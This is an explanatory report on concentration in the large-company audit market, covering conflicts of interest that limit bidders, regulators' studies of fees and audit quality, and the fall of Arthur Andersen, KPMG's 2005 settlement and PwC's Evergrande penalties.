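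The remaining two cases had more to do with audit firms' own preferences. One company invited five firms and received two bids, even though none of the three that declined was selling it other services. It was happy with its eventual auditor but would have liked all five to bid. The other company could not reappoint its auditor and excluded a second firm, partly over potential conflicts. Two others then declined, one because of the cost of bidding and a lack of staff, and the other because the client would have added to its existing exposure. Conflicts played some part in four of the five cases but were rarely the only reason.

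The authority also had information on 155 occasions when a company approached one of the Big Four or one of three challengers and the firm did not submit a formal bid. The Big Four gave their other work for the company as the reason in about 57 per cent of their cases. None of their other reasons, such as a low chance of winning, accounted for more than 10 per cent. The challengers seldom mentioned other work and more often cited a lack of experience in the sector or of a relationship with the company. However, it was often unclear whether a firm had turned down the invitation or had failed to make the shortlist.

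The 57 per cent covers only firms that a company approached, so it largely leaves out auditors that had to rotate off, because companies had little reason to invite them. The authority looked at rotation separately. Among the three Big Four firms that gave usable data, rotation explained about 40 per cent of the tenders in which they did not bid, 82 in total. This is probably an underestimate, because the firms could not always identify past tenders they had missed.

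KPMG replied that most companies had at least three bidders and that large companies as a group had enough choice for strong competition. It added that the Competition Commission had found strong competition in tenders in 2013. PwC described competition for large audits as "fierce". The authority agreed that most tenders had three bidders, but said that the rules on rotation and other services had changed the market since 2013.

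The firms are right about the typical tender, and the companies' answers support them. Even some companies left with two bidders were content with the result. But when a company has only two bidders and one performs badly, its audit committee has no real choice.

### Four firms compared with eight

A simple calculation shows why conflicts matter so much in a market of four. Suppose that the current auditor cannot bid and that each of the other three has a conflict with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. Fewer than two firms remain if all three have conflicts or if exactly two of them do:

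0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216

So in 21.6 per cent of tenders the company has one eligible firm or none. With eight firms, as in the 1980s, seven remain after the current auditor drops out. Fewer than two are eligible if all seven have conflicts or if six do:

0.3⁷ + 7 × 0.7 × 0.3⁶ = 0.0002 + 0.0036 = 0.0038

That is about 0.4 per cent. Doubling the number of firms makes the problem more than 50 times rarer, even though the proportion of firms with conflicts stays the same.

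In practice, a company that has a conflict with one firm is more likely to have conflicts with others. A bank with operations in 60 countries may buy advice from every large firm, while a chain of pubs may buy it from none. Suppose half of all companies are like the bank and have a 0.5 probability of a conflict with each firm, while the rest have a probability of 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the results differ from those for independent conflicts.

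| Chance that fewer than two firms can bid | Four firms | Eight firms |
|---|---|---|
| Every company equally likely to have conflicts | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Conflicts concentrated in half the companies | 26.4% | 3.1% |

Concentrating conflicts of interest in the same companies makes only a modest difference to the chance of a shortage when there are four audit firms, but it makes a shortage about eight times as likely when there are eight. Adding audit firms helps less if the same companies have ties to all of them.

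A company can also protect its choice of auditor by buying all its tax advice and consulting from a single firm, because a conflict can then exclude that firm but not the other two candidates. To do this, the company has to think about its next audit when it hires consultants, and it has fewer consultants to choose from.

Firms can also clear some conflicts before they bid, so 30 per cent is probably too high an estimate of those that remain. The study's figures suggest a rough range. If neither the current auditor nor any challenger ever bid, each of the other three firms would have to stay out of about 9 per cent of tenders for a quarter of tenders to have fewer than three bidders. If the current auditor could always bid but challengers still never did, each of the four firms would have to stay out of about 24 per cent. The true rate is probably between the two, or slightly higher because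 challengers sometimes bid, and it includes firms that stayed out for reasons other than a conflict. At 9 per cent, a company would have fewer than two eligible firms in only about 2 per cent of tenders. The illustration is therefore more useful for explaining how a small market can run out of auditors than for predicting how often it will.

### The American review of the rules

The calculation also shows that regulators could increase choice without adding any firms, by making fewer ties count as conflicts. American companies have asked for this. In June 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that two directors had recently told him the independence rules left their company with no choice of auditor. They asked him to reconsider the rules and argued that choice itself protects investors (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*).

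Hohl denies that the SEC wants to weaken the rules, and it has so far proposed no changes. In December 2025 he said his office was beginning to explore whether the rules needed updating now that companies and auditors both use AI, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). NYSSCPA, the accountants' society of New York State, reported that when he was asked in an interview about companies' AI partnerships, he said AI complicated the rule on business relationships.

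By July 2026 he had a three-stage plan. *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American auditors, describes it. First, SEC staff will update their published answers to common questions. They will then work with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors under the SEC, to bring its separate independence rules into line. The board adopted those rules on a temporary basis more than two decades ago, and some now conflict with newer versions. Hohl had suggested in May that the board could revise or scrap them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). In the third stage, the SEC may revise its own rules, but it would not propose anything before 2027.

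Clearer guidance could encourage bids from firms that stay out because they are unsure whether a tie to the company counts as a conflict, and it would do investors little harm. Narrowing the rules would also bring in more bidders, but some would have ties that the current rules are meant to prevent. Shareholders would have to judge whether a choice of three auditors, one of which also sells consulting to the company, is better than a choice of two that don't.

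### What the rules leave in place

Independence rules apply to one auditor and one client at a time. They can stop a firm from selling tax advice to a company while it audits that company's accounts, but the firm still makes most of its money by selling services to companies, including those it used to audit or may audit later.

The rules have greatly reduced the non-audit services that auditors sell to their audit clients. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the Big Four's income from these services fell from about 55 per cent of audit fees in 2011 to 38 per cent in 2018. For FTSE 350 clients it was about 20 per cent. But the firms' income from non-audit services rose by 46 per cent between 2012 and 2018, while their audit fees rose by 30 per cent. By 2018 audits made up 17 to 25 per cent of each firm's income in Britain.

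Audit partners share in consulting profits because each firm pays its partners from a single pool. The firms replied that the pool has little effect on any individual. They said a partner gains far more from a good score for audit quality than from a small rise in consulting profits, and that a scandal over a bad audit would damage the whole business. The authority found that, in many cases, revenue and profitability counted for more than audit quality when the firms set partners' pay. It also argued that the pool affects what partners decide together, even if it hardly affects how one partner treats one client, because audit partners who profit from consulting have less reason to object when the firm puts consulting first.

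Rotation also gives an auditor a reason to stay on good terms with a client it is about to lose, because once the audit ends it can sell the company services that the rules had barred. The authority identified six FTSE 350 companies in four sectors that had changed auditor, including HSBC, Shell and Aviva. In every case the departing firm went on to earn annual fees from other work, ranging from about 60 per cent of its last audit fee to more than double it.

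Six companies are too small a sample to show how common this is, and the fees are not evidence that any auditor was lenient with its client. A firm that knows a company well would be an obvious choice as a consultant, even if its last audit was strict. But an auditor in its nineteenth year with a client knows that the managers whose figures it is questioning may soon be able to hire it as a consultant.

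Income from other services also affects whether a firm bids for an audit at all. PwC told a parliamentary committee that its profit margin was 18 per cent on audits and 26 per cent on other services. At those margins, a £4 million audit makes a profit of £720,000, and so does about £2.8 million of consulting. A firm that would have to give up more than that in consulting each year to take the audit would make less profit. In banking, total audit fees between 2012 and 2017 were 13 per cent of what the audit firms earned from other services. In mining they were 43 per cent. Not all of the other work would have to stop, but at many banks an audit is not the most profitable work a firm could do.

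Firms keep doing some audits because, they say, their reputation as auditors helps them sell their other services. The authority concluded that they had reason to keep enough audits to maintain that reputation, but not necessarily to compete hard for more. Losing a tender also matters less to a firm because it can sell the company other services instead.

Because audit firms also want consulting work, some audit committees tell a firm that it will get no other work from the company unless it bids for the audit. This can produce an extra bidder, but only if the firm has staff to spare. Audit partners fell from 22 per cent of the Big Four's partners in 2011 to 19 per cent by the time of the study.

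## What regulators and researchers found about price and quality

A company with only two or three possible auditors might pay too much for its audit, or get a poor one. Governments in America and Europe and academic economists have looked for signs of both since Enron collapsed. The official studies used much the same facts about the market but reached different conclusions.

### Similar facts and different verdicts

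The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditors, also ordered Congress's investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study mergers among audit firms. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) described the market for large audits as an oligopoly. Four firms audited more than 78 per cent of American public companies, and those companies made 99 per cent of all public companies' sales. The agency found no evidence that this concentration had done harm so far, but warned that it might.

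Five years later, for *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), GAO surveyed 595 companies, of which 73 per cent replied. Among those in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, 82 per cent said they would have three or fewer firms to choose from if they had to replace their auditor. About 60 per cent thought there was too little competition for their audit. GAO nevertheless concluded, in the report's title, that concentration in this market "Does Not Call for Immediate Action".

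The 82 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks because it mostly reflects a preference for the Big Four. The companies did not count their current auditor, so a client of one Big Four firm that would consider only the other three had three choices. In the same survey, 86 per cent of large companies said they were unlikely to pick a mid-sized firm, and none was likely to pick a smaller one. A better sign of discontent is that 57 per cent of large companies said they did not have enough firms to choose from, up from 43 per cent in the 2003 survey. The 2008 results have a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points, so part of that rise could be chance.

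Nearly all of these companies (96 per cent) bought some non-audit services from a Big Four firm, but independence rules seemed to limit their choice of auditor less than that figure might suggest. Of those that had kept their auditor since 2003, only 9 per cent said restrictions on using other firms had been of great importance in the decision. A few told GAO that they deliberately kept at least one large firm free of prohibited work.

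| Study | Main question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2003 | What did the mergers do to choice, fees and quality? | Market shares, survey of large companies | An oligopoly, but no sign of harm yet |
| GAO, 2008 | Does concentration affect fees or choice, and can smaller firms reduce it? | Two surveys, interviews, statistical model of fees | No immediate action |
| House of Lords committee, 2011 | Why is the market concentrated, and what did auditors do before the banking crisis? | Written and oral testimony | Competition authorities should investigate |
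| Competition Commission, 2013 | Does any feature of the market restrict competition? | Surveys, case studies, firms' records | Yes, but no need to restructure the firms |
| Competition and Markets Authority, 2019 | Why do audits fall short, and does the market contribute? | Tenders, inspection results, firms' finances | Yes, and the market will not correct itself |
| European Commission, 2017 to 2024 | How is the market developing under EU rules? | Returns from national regulators | Still highly concentrated |

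The European Commission's monitoring reports are the least ambitious of these studies, because they describe concentration and quality side by side without estimating whether one affects the other. A 2014 EU regulation requires national regulators to report on concentration, deficiencies in auditors' work and the performance of audit committees, and the Commission compiles the results. Estimating an effect from this material would be hard anyway, because inspectors in different countries choose and grade audits differently.

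The American and British verdicts differ partly because the investigators applied different tests. GAO looked for harm that had already happened. It found little, and every proposed remedy had serious drawbacks, so it recommended nothing. Under British law, the Competition Commission had to decide whether any feature of the market prevented, restricted or distorted competition. It could conclude that companies found it hard to compare and switch auditors, and order remedies, without first calculating how much those companies had overpaid.

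They also disagreed about whose opinion of an audit counts. The 2008 survey went to the chairs of audit committees, and most of the people the agency interviewed about quality thought it had improved. Four, including academics and a former regulator, worried that concentration was making quality worse. The Competition Commission thought auditors had reason to satisfy a company's executives instead of its shareholders. If so, a company's satisfaction is weak evidence of a good audit, because it may be pleased partly by the auditor's leniency.

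Timing also mattered, because the 2008 report came out in January, before the worst of the banking crisis. Some of those interviewed for it credited Sarbanes-Oxley with better audits. Three years later, a group of investors who advised the American audit regulator said the crisis had been the first big test of those reforms and that auditors had failed it. The House of Lords committee called the claim that bank auditors had done everything required of them "disconcertingly complacent", according to the Competition and Markets Authority. The committee criticised the auditors and speculated that concentration might be to blame, but it never directly examined audit quality, according to *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013).

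By 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority had more evidence. The retailer BHS and the construction company Carillion had collapsed, the FRC's inspections had found widespread shortcomings, and milder remedies had had a few years to take effect. Oxera's *Four-ever?*, an analysis by an economic consultancy, notes that the Competition Commission had expected its measures to increase choice. But Grant Thornton had six FTSE 350 clients in both 2013 and 2016, while BDO went from eight to five.

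The American agency had fairly good evidence about fees, so its caution there was reasonable. It had much less evidence for its view of quality, which it based mainly on the opinions of the people who choose the auditors and of others in the industry.

### Do companies pay more?

American audit fees rose steeply after 2000. By 2006 the median fee was about $3.2 million for companies with revenue above $1 billion and $111,000 for those below $100 million. The median fee as a share of assets almost tripled for the larger companies and more than quadrupled for the smaller ones.

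That pattern does not fit concentration very well as an explanation. The Big Four were leaving the small companies' market at the time, and their share of those audits fell from 44 to 22 per cent between 2002 and 2006. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that part of the market went down from 1,400 to about 800, which counts as unconcentrated. Fees therefore rose fastest where there was most competition. (Auditors blamed more complicated accounting standards, new audit requirements and the cost of staff.)

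GAO also built a statistical model of the audit fees companies paid between 2000 and 2006. The model compared industries with more and less concentrated audit markets, and allowed for the client's size, whether its financial year ended in the busy season, how often it had changed auditor and other factors. Companies in industries with more concentrated audit markets generally did not pay more. Among the largest companies, those in industries where the audit market was 10 per cent more concentrated than average paid about half a per cent more, or $16,000 on a fee of $3.2 million. By comparison, companies whose auditors also had to check their internal controls, as Sarbanes-Oxley required, paid about 45 per cent more.

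Individual firms charged more in industries where they had a large share of the audits. But the premium was similar for small clients, which had many other firms to choose from, so the agency thought the higher fees probably reflected expertise rather than market power.

These results are little help in predicting what would happen if there were eight large firms again. The most concentrated industries in the model had an index above 3,500 and the whole market stood at 2,300, so a large company was always buying in a concentrated market. Comparing the two might show whether fees are higher in a very concentrated market than in a fairly concentrated one, but not whether both are higher than they would be in a competitive market. GAO said that its data did not allow it to conclude that fees were competitive.

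Other studies of fees disagree with each other. A 2006 Oxera report for the British government and the FRC found that concentration had raised fees, while a US Treasury committee found no evidence of this in 2008, as Francis and colleagues note. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* cites several papers that associate concentration with higher fees, and one, by Pearson and Trompeter (1994), that found lower fees in more concentrated markets. Concentration could lower fees, given the economies of scale that encouraged the mergers.

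### What a choice of auditor is worth

A lack of choice can also hurt a company even if fees stay the same, because it may have to hire an audit firm that suits it less. Gerakos and Syverson, in *Competition in the Audit Market*, estimate this loss in dollars. Suppose one firm offers to do an audit for $3 million and another for $2.8 million. If the company picks the more expensive firm, it must think that firm is worth at least $200,000 more. From many such choices, economists can estimate how much companies value each available firm, and so how much they would lose if one disappeared.

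Gerakos and Syverson estimated that if one Big Four firm exited, the loss of choice would cost American companies $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year, even if fees stayed the same. That equals 11 to 16 per cent of the $11 billion that public companies paid for audits in 2010. Weaker competition could add $300 million to $500 million to their audit bills. Forcing companies to change auditor every ten years would cost them more, $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion a year, because every company would periodically lose the firm it had chosen.

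In a later article, *Audit firms face downward-sloping demand curves*, Gerakos and Syverson (2017) concluded that the audit market was far from perfectly competitive. An audit firm that raises its fee loses only some of its clients, whereas a firm in a perfectly competitive market would lose all of them if it charged slightly more than its rivals.

These estimates measure what an auditor is worth to the company that hires it. A company might prefer a firm because it knows the oil industry or has an office in Jakarta, which would also benefit shareholders. It might also prefer a firm whose partners raise few objections. The company's choices look the same in either case, so the calculation would count losing an agreeable auditor as a harm. This problem especially affects the figures for rotation, since one purpose of rotation is to break up relationships that the company would like to keep.

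### Why concentration could lower quality, or raise it

The usual worry is that firms with few rivals have little reason to try hard. An unhappy client has only two or three other auditors to turn to, and they may be no better. Each firm can then skimp on senior staff or put off improving its methods without losing much business.

Linda DeAngelo, an American accounting researcher, made the classic argument on the other side in 1981. She defined audit quality as the chance that the auditor both discovers a misstatement and reports it. Reporting depends on how much the auditor would lose by displeasing the client. An existing client is worth more to an auditor than a new one because the auditor has already paid to learn the client's business, so the client can threaten to take that value away by switching auditors.

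A simplified version shows why she thought size would help. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth the same profit r, and one of them threatens to leave unless the auditor accepts some doubtful figures. If the auditor refuses, it loses r. If it gives in, there is a probability p that outsiders find out, and a fraction f of its other clients then leave because investors no longer trust its signature. The expected loss from giving in is p × f × (n − 1) × r, so the auditor does better to refuse if

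p × f × (n − 1) > 1

If p is 5 per cent and f is 20 per cent, honesty is more profitable only for an auditor with more than 101 clients. An auditor with 20 clients would give in, while one with 500 would be risking about five times as much as it stood to gain.

One difficulty is that a client can matter far more to the partner who signs the report than to the firm, so the firm has to make its partners care about the reputation of the whole business. Another is that f, the fraction of clients that would leave, depends on their alternatives. In a market with many good auditors they can go elsewhere, but if the alternatives are two firms that sell them consulting, many will stay. A merger of two equal firms doubles n but leaves clients with fewer places to go. If f falls by more than half as a result, the merged firm has less reason to be honest than its two predecessors had. DeAngelo's argument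 therefore supports large auditors, but not necessarily a market with only a few of them.

Less competition might also help by limiting opinion shopping, in which a company that dislikes its auditor's view looks for another firm that will take a more favourable one. With fewer firms to choose from, the company is less likely to find one. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition*, found that American companies did succeed in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where auditors competed most. Competition makes auditors try harder to please the people who appoint them, which is good for shareholders only if those people want a strict audit.

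### Evidence from countries and cities

Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so most study the audited accounts. A common measure uses accruals, the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow, which arises when income or costs are booked in a different period from the cash. A company that reports a profit of £10 million but generated £7 million of cash has £3 million of accruals. Most accruals are legitimate, but they depend on managers' estimates, so a manager who wants to improve the results will usually adjust those estimates. Researchers often predict a company's accruals from its sales, equipment and profitability, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted figures as a sign of manipulation.

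Francis and colleagues applied this approach to 55,408 annual results from companies in 42 countries that used a large international audit firm between 1999 and 2007. (Arthur Andersen counted as one until 2001.) They also checked whether companies avoided reporting losses and whether they recorded bad news promptly. The study distinguishes two kinds of concentration. One is the Big Four's combined share of clients, which averaged 59 per cent and ranged from 17 per cent in China to 93 per cent in Hungary. The other is how unequally the large firms divided their part of the market within each industry.

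The two kinds of concentration had opposite effects. Where the Big Four had a larger combined share, their clients had smaller accruals, reported losses more often and recognised them sooner, which suggests better audits. The accounts were worse on every measure where one or two of the four dominated the others. The paper suggests that regulators, who had worried mainly about the Big Four's combined share, should have worried about dominance within the group.

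In Britain as a whole, the Big Four firms divide FTSE 350 audit fees almost equally, but market shares within individual industries can be far more uneven. In the United States in 2006, one firm had 77 per cent of the audit market for agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, while another had 1 per cent.

The first finding may also have cause and effect reversed. Clients of smaller auditors also had better accounts where the Big Four were strong, although the effect was weak. Francis and colleagues suggest that investors in some countries demand good audits, which drives weaker auditors out of the market for listed companies. The Big Four's share would then be high because quality was high. The study also leaves out banks, whose audits most alarmed the House of Lords, and utilities.

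Studies within a single country avoid differences in law and accounting standards, but two American papers that compared cities reached opposite conclusions. In *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality*, Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang (2013) found that unexplained accruals were smaller in cities with more concentrated audit markets, which suggests that the accounts there were better.

Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, studied companies that would have missed stock analysts' profit forecasts between 2003 and 2009 without discretionary accruals. For example, if analysts expect $1.00 a share and a company has earned 97 cents, a generous accounting estimate worth four cents lets it report $1.01. Companies in cities with more concentrated audit markets were more likely to meet forecasts this way. The researchers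 interpreted this as a sign that dominant auditors become complacent and less sceptical.

Both could be right. Auditors in concentrated cities might generally limit their clients' accruals but give in over the last few cents, which matter a great deal to managers and are usually too small for the auditor to call a serious error.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, used restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. They counted only those caused by a failure to follow accounting rules, and found more of them in cities with more competition among auditors. This supports the view that competition can lower quality. But an error leads to a restatement only if someone notices it, so a city with few restatements may have careful auditors or undetected errors. Errors may go undetected perhaps because companies there rarely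 change auditor and no new firm looks at the old accounts.

### Are bigger firms better?

Researchers have also tested whether large audit firms do better audits than small ones, as DeAngelo predicted. Most studies have found that they do, but large firms also tend to have bigger, more established clients. To allow for this, researchers estimate how likely each company was to choose a large auditor, given characteristics such as its size and profitability. They then compare pairs of companies with a similar likelihood, where one chose a large auditor and the other didn't. An influential analysis that used this method found that the difference in quality disappeared.

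DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, suspected that the earlier finding, that differences between clients explained the large firms' advantage in audit quality, depended on how researchers had matched the clients. Matching involves many choices, such as how similar two companies must be and whether one company can be the match for several others. DeFond and colleagues tried a large number of random combinations of these choices, and most combinations showed an advantage for the large firms on most measures of quality. They therefore thought it too early to say that client differences explained the advantage.

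The average Big Four audit is therefore probably better than the average audit by a smaller firm, which is consistent with the FRC's 2026 inspections. This does not imply that four large firms do better work than eight would, since Deloitte was already a large firm before the mergers of 1989.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers cannot assign audit market concentration at random. A city's audit market may be concentrated because the city has only a few large companies, and those companies may differ from others in many ways that affect their accounts. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they know about, such as size and debt.

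The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 was the closest thing to an experiment, because it removed a large firm for reasons unrelated to most of its clients. But Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in the same year, so it is hard to separate the effect of having one firm fewer from that of the new rules. The collapse also hardly changed the measure of inequality that Francis and colleagues used. The measure's average rose from 0.63 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 means that one large firm has all the work.

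The measures of quality are also rough. A fast-growing manufacturer has large accruals for legitimate reasons, because its customers have not paid yet. Inspectors grade whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and thought critically about it, so an audit can fail inspection even if the accounts are correct. Concentration is also a doubtful measure of competition, because four firms can have the same market shares whether or not they compete hard for audits. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* suggests that the evidence may be so mixed because competition is difficult to measure directly.

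These studies do not establish whether concentration in general has made audits better or worse. The fee studies suggest that any overcharging related to differences in concentration is small, while some quality studies link concentration to better audits and others to worse ones. None of the studies covers a market for very large audits with eight credible firms, which reformers would like to create.

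### KPMG's record in Britain

Both DeAngelo's argument and the ordinary case for competition require that a firm lose business when its work is poor. From 2015/16 to 2017/18, KPMG did worse in the FRC's inspections than the rest of the Big Four. In 2017/18, half of the FTSE 350 audits that inspectors examined at KPMG needed more than limited improvements, up from 35 per cent the year before. Carillion, which KPMG had audited for 19 years, collapsed in January 2018. Yet KPMG's share of audit fees held steady over the period and then rose.

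This looks like a market in which f, the fraction of clients that leave an auditor with a damaged reputation, is close to zero, but there are more innocent explanations. Companies need to hold a tender only every ten years, so most of KPMG's clients had no occasion to reconsider in those three years. The FRC examines only a couple of dozen audits at a large firm each year, and a client happy with its own audit team may have seen no reason to leave because of poor work on other audits. A firm's share of fees can also rise without new clients if it has to do more work on each audit to satisfy inspectors and charges for it.

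Even so, the delay is a problem. If clients take ten years to react, a partner deciding how hard to press a finance director today has little to fear from them. Conflicts of interest may also have left a company that wanted to leave KPMG in 2018 with few firms to move to.

KPMG eventually improved, and it did well in the 2025/26 inspections, like the rest of the Big Four. In the meantime, the FRC had inspected more of KPMG's audits, closely monitored its improvement plans and fined it £21 million over Carillion. Pressure from the regulator seems a more likely cause than fear of losing clients, since few had shown any sign of leaving.

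## What happens when a large audit firm fails or no auditor can be found

A regulator can pressure an audit firm whose clients stay despite poor work, as the FRC did with KPMG. But the heaviest penalty it can impose, a ban on auditing, also hurts those clients. If one of the Big Four disappeared, its clients would all need a new auditor at once, and most of the large ones would turn to the other three.

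### What the loss of one firm would do

An audit firm's main assets are its staff and its reputation, and it can lose both within weeks. Its clients then have to find a new auditor quickly, because listed companies must publish audited accounts by a deadline. In Hong Kong, a company that misses the deadline because it changed auditor risks having its shares suspended from trading, according to Accounting Today's *PwC probe spotlight shifts to Hong Kong after record China fine*. The new auditor also has little time to learn the business. PwC told the Competition and Markets Authority that any unplanned transfer of clients to another firm would make audits riskier.

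The surviving firms' clients would suffer too. Suppose a company audited by one of these firms reaches Britain's 20-year limit and must change auditor, and no challenger firm bids. It would have two candidates instead of the three it would have had before the failure. If each candidate has a 0.3 probability of a conflict of interest, the chance that fewer than two can bid is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for three candidates.

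The survivors would probably also take over the failed firm's consulting work, which would give each of them more conflicts of interest. If four firms each have a conflict with 30 per cent of companies, and three firms then divide the same work equally, each has a conflict with 40 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for a starting rate of 9 per cent, a more realistic guess based on British tenders.

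| Original rate of conflicts | Four firms | Three firms | Three firms that also take over the consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2% | 17% | 23% |
| 30% | 22% | 51% | 64% |

*Chance that fewer than two firms can bid*

The Competition and Markets Authority did not think a market of three large auditors could last under Britain's rules on rotation and conflicts. The authority might be able to use merger law to stop a rival from taking over a failed firm, but perhaps not to stop partners and staff from joining rivals a few at a time. It also doubted that smaller audit firms could take on many large audits at short notice.

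The authority accepted that such a failure was unlikely, because companies must have an auditor, cannot switch quickly and often judge a firm by the team they know.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen's case shows how quickly these protections can fail. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and the next month Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed documents about the company. On 14 March 2002 the US Justice Department announced an indictment of the whole firm for obstruction of justice. Andersen employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

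Several large clients, including Merck, Delta Air Lines and FedEx, had decided to leave by then, and hundreds more followed that spring. A jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. The SEC's rules barred firms with a criminal conviction from auditing public companies, and the firm agreed to stop by the end of August. The sentence, a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, came in October and had little further effect.

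The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005. It held that the jury instructions allowed a conviction without a finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The charge was not about the Enron audits, so the ruling did not vindicate them. It also came too late to save the firm, whose clients and partners had left three years earlier.

The indictment probably caused Andersen's collapse, but clients' early departures suggest the firm would have been in serious trouble anyway. A company that kept Andersen had to explain to its shareholders why they should trust its accounts. Once a few well-known clients had left, the rest also had to consider whether the firm would still exist when their next accounts were due.

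Nearly nine in ten of the former Andersen clients traced in GAO's 2003 study moved to the firms now known as the Big Four. Outside the United States, entire national Andersen firms joined other networks, and the British firm joined Deloitte. The European Commission approved that merger because it thought the number of large firms would fall from five to four whichever of them took over the British practice.

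The handover of Andersen's clients was less chaotic than it might have been. Many of Andersen's staff moved with the clients they knew, and the SEC let companies whose audits weren't finished file unaudited accounts on time and audited ones later. This suggests that the market can absorb the loss of a large firm. But Andersen's clients had four other large firms to turn to, and most moved before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on auditors selling various kinds of consulting to their audit clients took effect. If one of those four firms failed now, the remaining three would find it harder to take on its clients under today's rules.

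In 2008, GAO thought that the loss of another large audit firm would leave companies with fewer choices and could raise fees, although the SEC, the audit regulator and the Justice Department were ready to limit the disruption.

### KPMG's settlement in 2005

The Justice Department soon had to decide whether to risk such a loss. KPMG's American firm had sold wealthy clients tax shelters that produced at least $11 billion of artificial losses. In August 2005 the firm admitted wrongdoing, agreed to pay $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors filed a conspiracy charge but agreed to drop it if the firm complied with the terms until the end of 2006. A court dismissed the charge in January 2007.

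When Attorney General Alberto Gonzales announced the settlement with KPMG, he said that convicting an organization could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. He might have said the same about a large bank, and the Justice Department's guidelines told prosecutors to consider harm to employees and shareholders in any case against a company. His remarks are therefore weak evidence for the common assumption that prosecutors spared KPMG because only four large audit firms were left.

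KPMG had admitted what it did, while Andersen's settlement talks had broken down in 2002. Prosecutors were also making similar deals with companies in industries with plenty of competitors. The shortage of auditors was probably one consideration, but KPMG's settlement would make sense without it.

Prosecutors charged more than a dozen former KPMG partners and employees, but in 2007 a judge dismissed the case against 13 of them because the government had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees. This is a difficulty for one proposal GAO reviewed, which was to punish the partners or employees responsible and not the firm. Some people GAO consulted also thought this approach would give firms less reason to do good work.

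### PwC and Evergrande

In 2024 the Chinese authorities punished PwC Zhong Tian, PwC's firm in mainland China. It had been the largest auditor there by revenue in 2022, earning 7.92 billion yuan. PwC had audited the property developer Evergrande for almost 14 years, until early 2023. Evergrande defaulted in 2021 with liabilities of roughly $300 billion.

Evergrande recorded revenue from flats before it finished them and handed them over to buyers. Hong Kong's securities regulator found that the company had overstated its revenue by about 564 billion yuan in 2019 and 2020, according to WTOP News' *Hong Kong regulators fine PwC $166M over China Evergrande audit* (2026). That was more than half of the roughly 984 billion yuan Evergrande reported for those two years.

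PwC's auditors had good reason to notice that Evergrande's records were wrong. Hong Kong's audit regulator, the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council (AFRC, 2026), found that PwC's staff visited sites where buildings were still under construction but accepted records that described them as complete. They also let Evergrande's managers replace sites that the managers did not want them to inspect. The partner in charge brought in more than 80 per cent of his revenue from Evergrande and its subsidiaries, a self-interest threat that PwC's senior management never assessed.

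On 13 September 2024 the mainland authorities suspended PwC Zhong Tian for six months and took 441 million yuan ($62 million) in fines and confiscated income. They also closed its Guangzhou branch and penalised 11 accountants, four of whom lost their licences, as Caixin's *PricewaterhouseCoopers Zhongtian faces heavy fines and multiple impacts* (2024) reports. The securities regulator said the firm had helped cover up and "even condone" the fraud, according to CNN (2024).

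Most of the damage to PwC's business came before the penalty. The securities regulator had accused Evergrande of fraud in March, and by April officials were telling large state-owned companies to drop PwC. By July PwC had lost two thirds of its accounting revenue from companies listed on the mainland, according to The Irish Times' *PwC loses two-thirds of accounting revenues from clients listed in mainland China* (2024). Just over 20 of its 107 clients there had left, but they included some of the largest.

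The Star's *EY, KPMG benefit most from PwC China's regulatory problems* (2024) names three departing clients, Bank of China, China Life and PetroChina, which had paid PwC a combined 310 million yuan or so the year before. At that rate, PwC would have earned the amount of its penalty from them in 17 months.

Many of the clients that left PwC were state-owned, and officials had told them to leave, so market forces alone don't explain the departures. But private investors seem to have lost confidence too. Lu, Sun and Huang found that when news of PwC's negligence came out, shares in the mainland companies it audited fell more than shares in companies audited by the rest of the Big Four. Shares in the other three firms' clients also fell. Investors may therefore have begun to doubt large auditors in general, which would make switching to another one less reassuring.

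Most of the clients that left PwC found replacements quickly. By mid-June, 28 of the 34 companies that had ended their contracts had a new auditor, according to Yicai Global's *EY, KPMG, and Chinese Auditors Take On Former PwC Clients in China*. Eight chose EY, seven KPMG and seven Deloitte, and the remaining six chose other firms. Bank of China had yet to appoint anyone by mid-August.

EY offered PwC's former clients discounts of 10 to 20 per cent, two people told Reuters in a report published by The Star. It could afford this partly because it was spending less on finding clients. It also planned to raise starting pay for graduates by 10 per cent to attract staff. Even without PwC, the three remaining large firms were evidently enough for some price competition, at least for clients this desirable.

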